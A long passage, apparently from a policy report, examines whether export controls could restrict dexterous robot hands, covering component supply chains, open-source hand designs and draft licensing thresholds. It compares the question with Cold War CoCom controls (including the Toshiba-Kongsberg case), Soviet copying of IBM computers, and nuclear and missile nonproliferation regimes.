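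But ten million robots is a very large number, and a laboratory that builds a few hands needs very little magnet material. Electric cars, wind turbines and headphones use the same type of magnet, so a smuggler could take the magnets out of old products. Building enough mines, refineries and magnet factories outside China would take years. A magnet control could therefore limit mass production in other countries, but only with China's cooperation, and it would not limit production in China.

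If Brooks is right that touch is what robots lack, a chokepoint would matter most in touch sensors. Western companies still led in fingertip sensors in late 2025, but several Chinese companies already made advanced ones, and Beijing had made them a priority. The market for six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists in every direction, has shifted even further toward Chinese companies. ATI, an American company, led the world market, but Cheung reports that the Chinese company Link-touch had over 95 percent of shipments for humanoids within China in the first half of 2025. Another Chinese company, Kunwei, sold sensors for 30 percent less than ATI's equivalents.

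Some touch sensors need no special parts. Researchers can put a small camera behind a soft gel and watch how the gel deforms when it presses on something. Meta published a compact version, DIGIT, in 2020. Phones, cars and doorbells all contain small cameras, so a ban on selling them to robotics companies would not work. These sensors are bulky and their gel wears out, which leaves room for better ones, but researchers could start work with them without an export licence.

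Chips inside the robot are the most promising part for Western governments to control. China's robotics industry depends heavily on Nvidia, according to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Five leading Chinese companies were among the first to receive Nvidia's newest robot computer, Jetson Thor. American export controls have concentrated on data-centre chips and have mostly not restricted these smaller ones.

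SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, however, claims that Unitree's G1 humanoid contains no American components. Both accounts may be right, since Unitree sells several versions of the G1 and offers an Nvidia computer on its research models. If so, Nvidia's chips make the robots more capable, but a Chinese company can still build a walking robot without them. The robot can also send its heaviest calculations wirelessly to a data centre, and the hand needs only a cheap microcontroller.

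### Whether China still depends on foreign parts

In 2026, Cheung's testimony was still partly right. MERICS says China remains heavily dependent on Europe and Japan for high-end parts, and that Schaeffler, THK and NSK account for 90 percent of the supply of special ball screws. Cheung's October article gives the same figure for the same companies, but both may be drawing on one Chinese source, so they shouldn't count as separate findings. MERICS also cites a Chinese ranking of component makers that gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. But the ranking places American companies ahead of Chinese ones in complete modules such as hands.

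Outside the high end, the dependence has largely reversed. Chinese robot makers used to buy sensors and joints from Japan and elsewhere, but Vanguardia's *Por qué es casi imposible fabricar un robot sin China* reports that Chinese factories now make these too. A Bank of America analyst told the newspaper that it had become almost impossible to build a humanoid without Chinese parts. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), another Global Times article, describes a Shanghai company that sold 95,000 robot joints in 2025 and expected to ship over a million in 2026. The forecast comes from the company's brand director, but even half of it would be more than five times the 2025 figure.

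American robot makers have found it hard to do without these suppliers. Teddy Haggerty, who is trying to build humanoids on Long Island, concluded that a robot without any Chinese parts wasn't practical (The Indian Express, *America wants to make its own humanoid robots. That won’t be easy*). Rajat Bhageria, whose San Francisco company makes robotic arms that assemble ready meals, tried to move production of the arms' plastic grippers out of China, but some very good American machine shops told him they couldn't do it (CNN Chile, *Estados Unidos quiere independizarse de la tecnología china*). *财经观察：硬件短板让美国机器人行业担忧* (陈, 卓 and 任, 2026) quotes a Gavekal Technologies estimate that actuators alone make up 40 to 60 percent of a humanoid's parts cost.

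China owes much of this position to electric cars. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* notes that many important humanoid parts overlap with those in electric vehicles. A rule that covered these parts would therefore interfere with the car industry, and robot makers could look for substitutes among its many suppliers. Hands benefit less from this overlap than legs do. TrendForce's *Development of China’s Humanoid Robot Industry* says shrinking the components remains far harder than making parts to automotive standards.

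Coefficient Giving has asked, but not answered, whether robotics has any component that only one actor produces and others would struggle to copy. Robot hands don't seem to have one. The closest candidates are China's magnets, Japanese and European machine tools, and Nvidia's robot computers, and no single government controls all three. An effective restriction on parts would need the United States, Japan, several European countries and China to agree.

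### Hands that anyone can build

Even if all those governments agreed on controls, they would have trouble restricting designs that are already public. One is the LEAP Hand, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023 and which Wang and colleagues compared with their AI-designed hand. The LEAP Hand's designers say it costs about $2,000 and takes four hours to assemble. A builder prints the plastic parts and bolts them to 16 servos, small boxes that each contain a motor, gears and a controller. Robotis, a South Korean company, makes the servos, and schools and hobbyists use similar ones in robot kits.

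| Open design | Driven degrees of freedom | Approximate cost of parts | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Hand | 16 | $2,000 | Four fingers with servos in the joints |
| ORCA | 17, including the wrist | Under 2,000 Swiss francs | Five fingers that tendons pull from the forearm |
| Amazing Hand | 8 | Under €200 | Four fingers with two small servos each |

ORCA, from ETH Zurich, is the most ambitious of these. One person can build it in under eight hours. Its fingertips have touch sensors, and its joints pop out under too much force instead of breaking. It ran for over 10,000 cycles, about 20 hours, without a hardware failure, and stopped only because the experiment was over. Pollen Robotics, a French company owned by Hugging Face, designed the Amazing Hand, which weighs about 400 grams and has all its motors inside the hand, so it can fit on many robot arms.

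None of these hands could do a mechanic's work. LEAP's fingers are thick because they have motors inside them, and the standard version can't detect touch. The Amazing Hand can grasp many things, but with only two motors per finger, it has limited ability to move an object within its grip. ORCA's 20-hour test is encouraging, but it covers less than a day of continuous work and is very short compared with the million cycles that Robonaut 2's tendons survived.

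However, they're good enough for research. A laboratory can print new parts when a $2,000 hand wears out, and it can use the hand to train control software that later runs on better hardware. A government could restrict future designs, but these files are on thousands of computers in many countries, and an AI system could also use them as a starting point.

### What export law covers

The United States already controls exports of some robots. Its Commerce Control List of sensitive goods has for years included them under the code 2B007. This entry covers robots designed for places with explosive munitions, robots that can operate above 30,000 metres, and robots that can absorb more than 5,000 grays of radiation without losing performance. (About 5 grays kills roughly half the people exposed to it.) It also covers controllers and end-effectors specially designed for these robots. An end-effector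 is the device at the end of a robot's arm, such as a gripper, a welding tool or a hand. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, has a matching entry.

Other entries cover robots that handle high explosives, and remote manipulators that let an operator work through a radiation shield at least 0.6 metres thick. A broader entry, 2B997, covers robots that use sensor readings to change their own programs as they work, but exporters need a licence under it for only a few destinations, such as North Korea. These thresholds apply to robots useful for making weapons or working in extreme places. None of them concerns fingers, joints or dexterity, and an ordinary hand on a factory robot falls outside them.

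The US definition of a robot also leaves out mechanisms that can be operated only by hand or by remote control. Like Butler's criterion, this exclusion depends on who controls the machine, and an owner can later connect a remote-controlled hand to an AI system.

US export rules exempt technology and software that come out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, a policy that goes back to a directive President Reagan issued in 1985. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely, and for which they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A university can therefore publish drawings of a new hand, its test data and its control code without a licence. If the university lets a sponsor veto publication, it can lose the exemption.

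The exemption covers knowledge but not objects, so a university still needs a licence to ship a controlled hand abroad. The licence requirement doesn't protect much when the drawings are enough to build another hand.

The government could narrow the exemption, as it has already done for guns. A file that is ready to go into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm can remain under export controls even after it is posted publicly online. A similar rule could cover printable robot hands. Researchers would probably challenge it in court, and they'd have a decent case, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The rule also wouldn't bind a designer in Zurich who works without American technology.

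Export law also leaves hands made for domestic use alone, so the commenter's ban would need a new law on manufacture.

### Drafting a threshold

A government could require a licence to make or export any robot hand that has at least 10 independently driven degrees of freedom and can press with at least 5 newtons (roughly the weight of half a litre of water) at each of three or more fingertips. Because a hand would have to meet both tests, the rule would not cover strong but simple grippers or delicate hands too weak for most repairs.

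| Hand | Driven degrees of freedom | Strength | Needs a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotiq 2F-85 factory gripper | 1 | Grips with up to 235 N | No |
| Bebionic prosthetic hand | 5 | Grips with about 140 N | No |
| Amazing Hand | 8 | Any | No |
| Schunk SVH robot hand | 9 | Any | No |
| Robonaut 2 | 12 | Holds over 9 kg | Probably |
| LEAP Hand | 16 | About 9 N per fingertip | Yes |
| Shadow hand | 20 | Holds 4 kg | Probably |

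The LEAP hand's figure of 9 newtons is an estimate that comes from dividing the torque its standard motors can briefly produce, about 0.9 newton-metres, by a finger length of 0.1 metres. An inspector can't be certain how to classify Robonaut 2 or the Shadow hand under the rule from how much they hold, because a hooked finger can carry a load even if its tip presses weakly. The inspector would have to test each fingertip in a standard position for a standard length of time.

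The rule exempts the hands that amputees and ordinary factories use, and it covers the research hands. But it misses the Schunk hand, which moves about 20 joints with nine motors, one fewer than the threshold. Designers could get other hands under the threshold by linking joints so that one follows another, as in Robonaut's hand, and they would lose only some independent movement.

Nine motors are also enough for a dexterous hand. In the early 1980s, Kenneth Salisbury designed a robot hand with three fingers, each with three driven joints. He chose nine joints because three let a fingertip move in all three directions, and three such fingertips can move and turn an object in any way within their reach, as long as they hold it without slipping. A maker could sell a modern version of this hand and stay just below the threshold.

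The government could lower the limit to nine to cover both of these hands, then to six when makers adapt again. A limit of six would start to cover the more advanced prosthetic hands, some of which have a separate motor to rotate the thumb. Counting every moving joint instead of every driven one would be worse, since the Bebionic has about 11 joints for its five motors.

An exemption for medical devices would let some buyers get around the controls. Psyonic, an American company, sells its six-motor Ability Hand to both amputees and robotics laboratories. A buyer could claim to need prosthetic hands and then bolt them onto robots. The government could require a prescription for each hand, but this would mean more paperwork and delay for people who have lost a hand.

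Makers could get around the force test even more easily by limiting the motor current in software. A finger would then press with 4.9 newtons during inspection, and the customer could remove the limit later. To prevent this, the rule would have to be based on the force that the motors and gears can physically produce. A maker could then sell the hand without its motors and let the buyer fit them, which takes an afternoon with an open design. If the rule also covered kits, it would have to define when a set of plastic fingers and ordinary servos counts as a robot hand.

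A practical test, such as having the hand start a loose bolt in a threaded hole, would come closer to measuring what people worry about. However, a maker who wanted the hand to fail could install bad control software. Chip makers can also design below a threshold, as Nvidia did after the first American controls of 2022, but cutting a chip's speed or its links to other chips takes away something AI developers need, while a hand with one fewer motor may be nearly as useful.

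Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically review the list of controlled computing technologies. A threshold for hands would need review even more often, because control software keeps improving. The table compares possible targets for such a rule. The ratings for AI chips follow Sastry and colleagues, and the others are rough judgements.

| | Easy to detect? | Easy to withhold? | Easy to quantify? | Few makers? |
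|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in data centres | Yes, in large clusters | Yes, even after installation | Yes | Yes |
| Finished robot hands | Only in mass production | Only before sale | Easy to count, hard to grade | No |
| Published hand designs and software | No | No | No | No |
| Small motors | No | Poorly, since substitutes exist | Yes | Only for the best ones |
| Harmonic reducers | Only in large orders | Less each year | Yes | Fairly few, in Japan and China |
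| Roller screws | Only in large orders | Yes, for the best ones | Yes | Yes, for the best ones |
| Neodymium magnets | No, once inside products | Mainly by China | Yes, by weight | Many firms, mostly in one country |
| Touch sensors | No | Poorly, since cameras can replace some | Partly | No |
| Onboard robot chips | No, once inside robots | Before sale | Yes | Nvidia leads, but others exist |

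## Denying machine tools and computers to the Soviet bloc

The United States, Japan and most of Western Europe ran similar controls from 1950 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which tried to keep militarily useful goods away from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. These goods included computers and the machine tools that cut precise metal parts. Conditions were about as good as a government could hope for, since nearly all the members were military allies who feared the same opponent, and trade with that opponent was a small part of their economies.

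### How CoCom worked

No treaty bound CoCom's members, and Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" among the United States and its allies. Its members included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, and Australia had joined by 1991. The committee kept three lists, covering nuclear goods, weapons, and dual-use goods. An item could go on the dual-use list if its main use was in making weapons, if it contained unique know-how that would help a weapons programme, or if the communist countries lacked it and probably couldn't develop it soon. The lists were secret, but companies could work out much of their content from the lists that each country published for its own exporters.

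CoCom could restrict an item only if every member agreed. A government that wanted to sell a restricted item had to ask for an exception, which every member also had to approve, normally within 18 days. For roughly the less sensitive half of the dual-use list, governments could decide by themselves.

CoCom, the committee that limited computer exports to the Soviet bloc, had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of around $500,000 a year. It had no computer system until 1976. It couldn't inspect anyone or punish a member, so enforcement depended on each country's customs officers and police. Some countries had very few people for this. In 1987 Norway had six officials handling export licences, while the American licensing office had 488.

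The members also disagreed about what to restrict. Trade with communist countries made up only 1.7 percent of American exports, but between 2 and 6 percent of all trade for the larger European countries, so a long list of restricted goods cost the Europeans more. The United States restricted many goods that CoCom didn't. Only 124 of the 214 categories on the American list matched CoCom's.

In 1976, CoCom's rules worked against a country that followed them. The Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten presses for shaping metal. The US government refused, then changed its mind because a French company was already selling similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. The French had never asked for one and never admitted to the sales, so CoCom turned the Americans down. The American company lost the order, though the Soviet Union could still get presses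 from the French company. According to Wrubel, the United States had generally overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressure would break up the committee.

### The propeller machines

The most famous violation involved submarine propellers. Navies find submarines mainly by listening, and a propeller makes noise in two ways. Pressure changes around the blades form bubbles that collapse loudly, a process called cavitation. Each blade also produces a pulse of sound as it passes through the disturbed water behind the hull. A seven-bladed propeller turning twice a second makes a steady 14-hertz tone, and tones this low travel far underwater. Curved, swept-back blades enter the disturbed water gradually, which weakens the tone, but they are hard to cut accurately.

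A spy ring led by the American John Walker had warned the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation looked for machines that could make quieter propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, which then approached Toshiba Machine, just over half owned by the electronics company Toshiba Corporation.

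Toshiba Machine could supply the MBP-110, a milling machine two storeys high that weighed over 220 tonnes. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) gives a price of $17.4 million for four. The machine could shape a propeller nine metres across and move along nine axes at once. An axis is a direction in which the cutter or the workpiece can move or turn, much like a degree of freedom in a robot. CoCom prohibited sales of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, provided the computers that controlled the machines, along with software for designing and cutting propellers.

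Toshiba Machine got its export licence easily. In May 1981, it asked Japan's trade ministry for permission to export a different model from the one it planned to ship. The model on the application didn't appear in the company's brochures. Toshiba Machine claimed that the machines had two axes and were for an electricity company in Leningrad. No official questioned this, and nobody noticed that the machines that left Japan weren't the ones on the permit. Press reports suggested that ministry staff had advised the company on how to get around the rules. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controller was for a simpler machine.

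The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Over 18 months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install them, and Soviet engineers travelled to Japan four times to check them. The contracts also included five years of service and spare parts. The Soviet Union had been building nuclear submarines for more than 20 years, but it still needed the suppliers' help to get these machines running. It also went back to Toshiba Machine for four five-axis machines, which cost $10.7 million and were described as drilling machines when they left Japan. Its willingness to risk another purchase suggests that it could not easily copy the first four machines.

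### How the sale came to light

Two accounts describe how the West found out about the sale. In one, the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office threatened to reveal it unless somebody paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. In the other, American defence officials worked it out from several clues, including quieter Soviet submarines. According to King's College London, both may be partly true.

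Even after American officials knew of the violation, it took them about a year to get Japan to admit it. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account by an officer who worked on the case, explains that Washington first confronted Japan in 1986. Japan denied the allegations then and again in December, the second time relying on information from Toshiba. The United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in January 1987, and Norway began a serious investigation soon afterwards. A Detroit newspaper published the story in April, and Japan admitted the violation between May and July.

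Investigators from an American law firm later concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the investigators' report also described how records were burned and how the company suppressed warnings from employees.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting anything to communist countries for a year, a ban that King's College London estimates cost the company over $100 million. The police arrested two employees, and senior executives resigned from both Toshiba Machine and its parent company. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Norway also ended all support for the equipment already in Leningrad, and Japan stopped Toshiba Machine from supplying spare parts. Withdrawing support was the only way left to affect the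 machines, and by then the shipyard had been using some of them for more than three years.

Congress wanted to go much further. One proposal would have banned imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, including their parent companies, for two to five years. IBM, Xerox, AT&T and other American companies lobbied against it because they depended on Toshiba's products. Apple, for example, had no other supplier for one of its printers. The Reagan administration also opposed the sanctions, worrying that they would make allies less willing to cooperate through CoCom. In August 1988, Congress passed a trade bill that included sanctions against the companies.

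American robot makers depend on Chinese suppliers at least as much as Apple depended on Toshiba, so the United States would find it hard to punish a Chinese company that broke an agreement on robot parts.

### Whether the machines made submarines quieter

A Pentagon official claimed that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion to make up for it, roughly 1,500 times the price of the nine-axis machines. King's College London reports estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion and considers the real figure difficult to determine. The officials who publicised the sale also had an interest in large estimates. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department leaked intelligence about the machines to argue for more spending on submarines.

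Soviet submarines were said to have become 20 times quieter, and Senator Jesse Helms said the distance at which NATO could hear them had fallen from 200 miles to 10. These claims are hard to reconcile. When sound spreads in every direction, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so making the source 20 times quieter divides the range by the square root of 20, from 200 miles to about 45. The range would fall to 10 miles only if the sound spread sideways through a layer of water, where intensity falls in proportion to distance. Real oceans are somewhere between these two cases, so Helms's figure looks like a worst case.

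The dates are a bigger problem for the claim that the machines were responsible.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1975 | The Soviet navy begins to concentrate on quieter submarines |
| 1978 | The first Victor III submarine enters service and turns out quieter than the US Navy expected |
| 1981 | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sign the contracts |
| December 1983 | Two of the nine-axis machines are in place |
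| Late 1984 | All four five-axis machines are running |
| Mid-1980s | The Akula, a much quieter submarine, comes close to American standards |

The first date comes from a Los Angeles Times article (1985) published almost two years before the scandal, when the newspaper had no reason to play down Toshiba's part. The Victor III can't have benefited from machines that arrived years after it entered service. Its designers probably made it quieter by mounting its machinery on flexible supports, a method the US Navy had used since the early 1960s.

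American listening equipment could still detect the Victor III by the low tones from its propeller. Once the machinery was quieter, the propeller would have been the obvious thing to improve, and the new machines were well suited to making better ones. Most likely, Soviet engineers had solved much of the noise problem by themselves and the machines helped them with an important remaining part. American officials weren't sure which machines had made the propellers. They first blamed the nine-axis machines, then decided that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers and the larger nine-axis ones were for aircraft carriers.

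Toshiba wasn't the only source of such machines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years. Many ended up in military factories, where some helped make submarine propellers. These sales make it even harder to attribute the quieter submarines to Toshiba. The quieting of the 1970s also doesn't prove that the Soviet Union could manage without Western tools, because it may already have had some.

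These sales were worse news for CoCom than the original scandal, because companies in at least six member countries had supplied the machines or their controllers. If only one company had cheated, better inspections in Japan might have been enough. When a buyer needs only a few machines, the restriction fails if even one seller is willing to supply them.

### Copying IBM's computers

The Soviet Union tried to keep up in computing by copying IBM. In 1964 IBM introduced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computer makers had several designs of their own, mostly incompatible with one another. In the late 1960s the government decided that the country and its East European allies should build a common family, known as Ryad, that would work like the IBM machines.

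Engineers could copy System/360 without taking one apart and reproducing every component. They mainly had to make the new computer obey the same instructions, which IBM described in its manuals, and they could build the circuits from whatever parts their own factories produced. Programs written for IBM's computers would then run on the copy with some changes. This saved a great deal of programming, and the Soviet Union was especially short of software. But Soviet engineers now had to wait for IBM to decide what came next.

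The first Ryad computers appeared in the early 1970s, seven or eight years after System/360. By then IBM had introduced its successor, System/370, and Soviet versions of that came out in the late 1970s, again about seven years behind. The real lag was somewhat longer than these dates suggest, because a factory may take years to produce a new model reliably and in large numbers. Wrubel notes that the Soviet Union also copied the Apple II personal computer.

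A steady lag in years can still mean a large difference in performance. If the best computers double in speed every D years, a copier who is L years behind has computers that are slower by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If computer speed doubles every two years, copies that lag by seven years are about 11 times slower. The same lag leaves copies behind by a factor of only 1.6 when a technology takes ten years to double in performance. Robot hands have improved much more slowly than computers, so a country that could only copy old hands would probably lose less than the Soviet Union did by copying old computers.

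In 1987 a panel of scientists and engineers reviewed American export controls in the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*. The panel had access to classified intelligence and estimated that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology. It thought the gap might be widening, particularly in computer science, because the Soviet Union depended on Western equipment that was generally out of date.

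### Denial or bad factories

The Soviet Union's own serious problems also contributed to the lag, so CoCom can't be credited with all of it. The political scientist Thane Gustafson, whom Wrubel cites, argued that the country couldn't make good use of advanced imports because they didn't fit into the rest of its industry. The 1987 panel concluded that reverse engineering was generally unproductive for many products, including dense computer chips. Someone who takes apart a modern chip can see the pattern of its circuits, but not how the factory kept the silicon pure or which temperatures it used.

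The Soviet Union was much closer to the West in weapons than in civilian technology, even though CoCom restricted military technology at least as strictly. Some of its equipment in the field was as modern as anything the West had deployed. The main difference was that the government gave weapons factories money and priority, though the panel noted that slow American procurement may also have helped the Soviet Union catch up. If denial had been the main cause of the lag, military technology should have lagged at least as far behind as civilian technology.

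Good machines weren't enough to make submarines quiet, because an excellent propeller helps little if the pumps rattle. The USS Gurnard, launched in the 1960s, was unexpectedly noisy despite its good design. The noise came from many small defects in suppliers' parts, and the US Navy had to impose strict checks throughout the supply chain. This was harder for the Soviet navy because its shipyards belonged to separate, powerful ministries.

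Still, there is good evidence that denial made a difference. In 1981 French intelligence obtained Soviet documents, known as the Farewell papers, that described how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. They showed that it had set aside the equivalent of well over $1 billion for these acquisitions in 1980, and that some kind of export control covered about 70 percent of the items it sought and eventually obtained. A government wouldn't spend that much to get around controls that didn't matter. But the programme often succeeded, and between 1976 and 1980 it met more than 3,500 specific requests from Soviet industry for equipment and documents.

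Denial and poor factories also made each other worse, because the factories struggled to use stolen designs and CoCom restricted the equipment that might have improved them. Soviet manufacturing and planning probably contributed more than denial to the lag in computers, since the designs were available and the copies still came out late. Denial probably mattered more for the few machines that make other advanced products. The 1987 panel called these "keystone" equipment and warned that even a handful could be very valuable to the Soviet Union, as the propeller machines were.

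For robotics, this favours controlling the machines that cut precision gears over controlling finished robot hands. Imported hands wear out, but a country with the machine tools can keep making new ones, as long as it has the engineers, materials and spare parts to keep the tools running.

### What the controls cost

The 1987 panel supported export controls but thought the American system was too broad. The evidence suggested that most of the benefit came from controlling a narrow range of goods, such as equipment for making dense chips, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments. These controls slowed the Soviet Union, raised the prices it paid and made it spend more on its own research.

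The controls mostly burdened trade between friendly countries. The Soviet bloc bought less than 1 percent of American exports, but CoCom members bought over 60 percent, and the United States required licences for some of that trade too. It also required foreign companies to get its permission before re-exporting certain American goods, or products that contained enough American parts. No other member formally did this. The panel feared that lost sales would reduce American companies' spending on research, which would weaken the technological lead the controls were supposed to protect.

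A second panel reviewed the controls as the Cold War was ending, in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The panel thought their economic cost couldn't be measured precisely. Most of industry's complaints concerned rules that only the United States imposed, and there were many stories of foreign manufacturers avoiding American parts to escape the paperwork. The panel wanted far fewer controls, with all the allies applying the same ones. It also found that the Soviet Union and its allies had continued to obtain restricted goods illegally through 1990, despite the reforms that followed the Toshiba scandal.

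*The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991), a history that accompanied the second study, argued that American policy had to adapt to dramatic political, economic and technological changes to work beyond the short term. Technology was spreading faster, and more countries could make advanced products. European support for dual-use controls was disappearing along with the Soviet threat. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996.

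The 1991 panel was more worried about weapons of mass destruction spreading to other countries. It thought controls on goods such as centrifuge and missile parts had little chance of lasting success unless the Soviet Union and China took part.

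## Denying centrifuges and rocket technology

CoCom tried to hold back a superpower that had its own scientists, spies and arms industry. Controls on uranium centrifuges and rockets have mostly targeted smaller countries, and Russia helped run them after the Cold War. These controls probably worked better than CoCom's for those reasons, but it's hard to say by how much.

### Why centrifuges became the test

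A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the rarer, lighter uranium atoms, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier ones. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. The same machines can make both, so a country can build a plant intending only to fuel power stations and decide about weapons years later. The previous method, gaseous diffusion, needed huge plants that only countries with large nuclear programmes could build. Centrifuge plants are small, use much less electricity and are hard to find.

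The United States began denying centrifuges to other countries before the technology worked well. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how Brazil tried to buy three centrifuges from a West German firm in 1954. The machines would have taken many years to produce enough material for a bomb, but the State Department still thought the sale was against American interests, and the occupation authorities in West Germany refused it.

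By 1960, better centrifuges had made the danger more serious. Union Carbide, which ran a government nuclear laboratory, estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden could use them to produce weapons material in about five years. Brazil or Israel would need about six and a half years, and a country with very little industry would need about eight, with outside help. The US government then persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their research secret. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, wasn't sure secrecy would work but thought it was "worth trying".

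The United States guarded its own research closely. According to Burr, only 495 Americans had held a clearance for centrifuge information by late 1966, compared with over 500,000 for nuclear weapons. But the government had already published the basic principles, much as researchers have now published complete designs for robot hands.

### The suppliers' lists

Governments later added export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 member governments and keeps two lists of controlled exports. The first covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. The NSG's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* explains that this list is called the Trigger List because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for international inspections. The second list covers dual-use goods, including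 machine tools and lasers.

According to the group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, it added the second list because a country that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty bought equipment that wasn't on the first list and used it to make items that were. A country could get around a list of finished robot hands in the same way.

NSG members each decide which exports to license, whereas CoCom's members could veto each other's exceptions. When one NSG member refuses a sale, it tells the others so that they can refuse too, a practice that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the "no undercut policy". Many governments also have catch-all rules that let them block the sale of any ordinary product they have reason to believe will help a weapons programme, but these rules are useful only if somebody already knows about the programme.

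### Kemp's case against technology controls

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (International Security, 2014) that export controls can't do what governments expect of them. He says nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help and without materials that the controls can realistically block. He thinks technology was once a barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, as industrial skills spread and basic centrifuges stayed much the same.

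He gives the historical figures in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Of the 20 countries that had acquired centrifuges, 17 started with small, simple machines, and 14 developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. The American and British programmes that began in 1960 each had no more than 15 technical staff, with no relevant experience, and took about 15 months to produce a design ready for mass production. Australia's programme was the slowest independent one on record, at almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six. The average was 25 months, and most programmes took between one and three years.

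Kemp's figures cover only the work up to a design that is ready for mass production. The country must still build a plant, run it and make a weapon, so his 25 months are compatible with Union Carbide's estimate of five to eight years.

The sample also includes only countries that succeeded, so its average doesn't show how many others would fail. Many of the 20 were rich industrial countries. Kemp recognises that some states can't organise the research. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions.

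His evidence about secrecy is stronger. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse, 34 years later. In 1964, American intelligence was confident that China had no centrifuge technology, although China had been working on it since 1961. A catch-all rule would not have helped against either programme.

### The Khan network

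A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor. In 1975 he stole designs and supplier information for Pakistan's weapons programme. Burr points out that espionage alone couldn't give Pakistan the bomb. Khan and his associates also had to buy equipment abroad, much of it dual-use, through secret procurement networks. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Iran received equipment as well as designs.

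This dependence on foreign suppliers let other governments interfere with purchases. Even Kemp says that early detection of the Pakistani and Iranian programmes helped governments do this and delay both programmes, although neither country gave up. In another chapter of Sokolski's book, Richard Cleary similarly concludes that refusing to transfer technology has sometimes caused delays, but rarely changes the mind of a government as determined as Pakistan's was.

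Iran started its centrifuge programme in the mid-1980s and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level a power station needs. That took about 20 years, nearly ten times Kemp's average, although his average covers only the time to an earlier stage. Libya's programme went undetected for about 16 years, and Libya gave it up in 2003 without ever having a working enrichment plant.

Kemp blames Khan for much of this delay. Khan supplied an unusually complicated design and incomplete drawings, and Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have made faster progress by itself. Buying from Khan also exposed his customers, because intelligence agencies were watching him. A very large share of what the United States knew about Libya's programme concerned its purchases. Kemp worries that if governments shut down the black market, the next country will develop its own centrifuges undetected.

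If a dozen engineers can do the job in two years, it's odd that three governments with their own programmes turned to stolen designs and smugglers instead. Maybe they misjudged how hard each route was, since a design that already works abroad looks safer than one nobody at home has tried. But the simple route may also be harder for Libya than it was for Britain. Kemp's history includes too few poor countries that worked entirely alone to settle this.

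Robot companies would face a similar choice under a restriction. They might waste years trying to smuggle in the best foreign gearboxes when a cruder robot hand built from local parts would have been good enough. Such mistakes could add some delay, but policymakers can't count on them.

### Controls on rockets

The rocket equivalent of the NSG is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the Group of Seven industrial countries set up in 1987. It now has 35 members and is also voluntary. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, traces it to American alarm over several events between 1978 and 1981, including a South Korean missile test and Iraq's attempt to buy retired rocket stages from Italy.

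*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) explains that the regime's strictest rules cover rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, along with their major components. Members should normally refuse to export these, and may not export factories for making them. They decide case by case whether to export a second category of mostly dual-use goods. The negotiators chose 500 kilograms as the weight of a fairly simple nuclear weapon, and 300 kilometres as the distance that would matter in the smallest regions where somebody might use one.

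A threshold for rockets is much easier to write than one for dexterous hands. Engineers can estimate a rocket's range and payload from its size and engines, and a software update won't make a small rocket perform like a large one. But the rules can't separate missiles from satellite launchers, because the technology is mostly the same.

### Condor II

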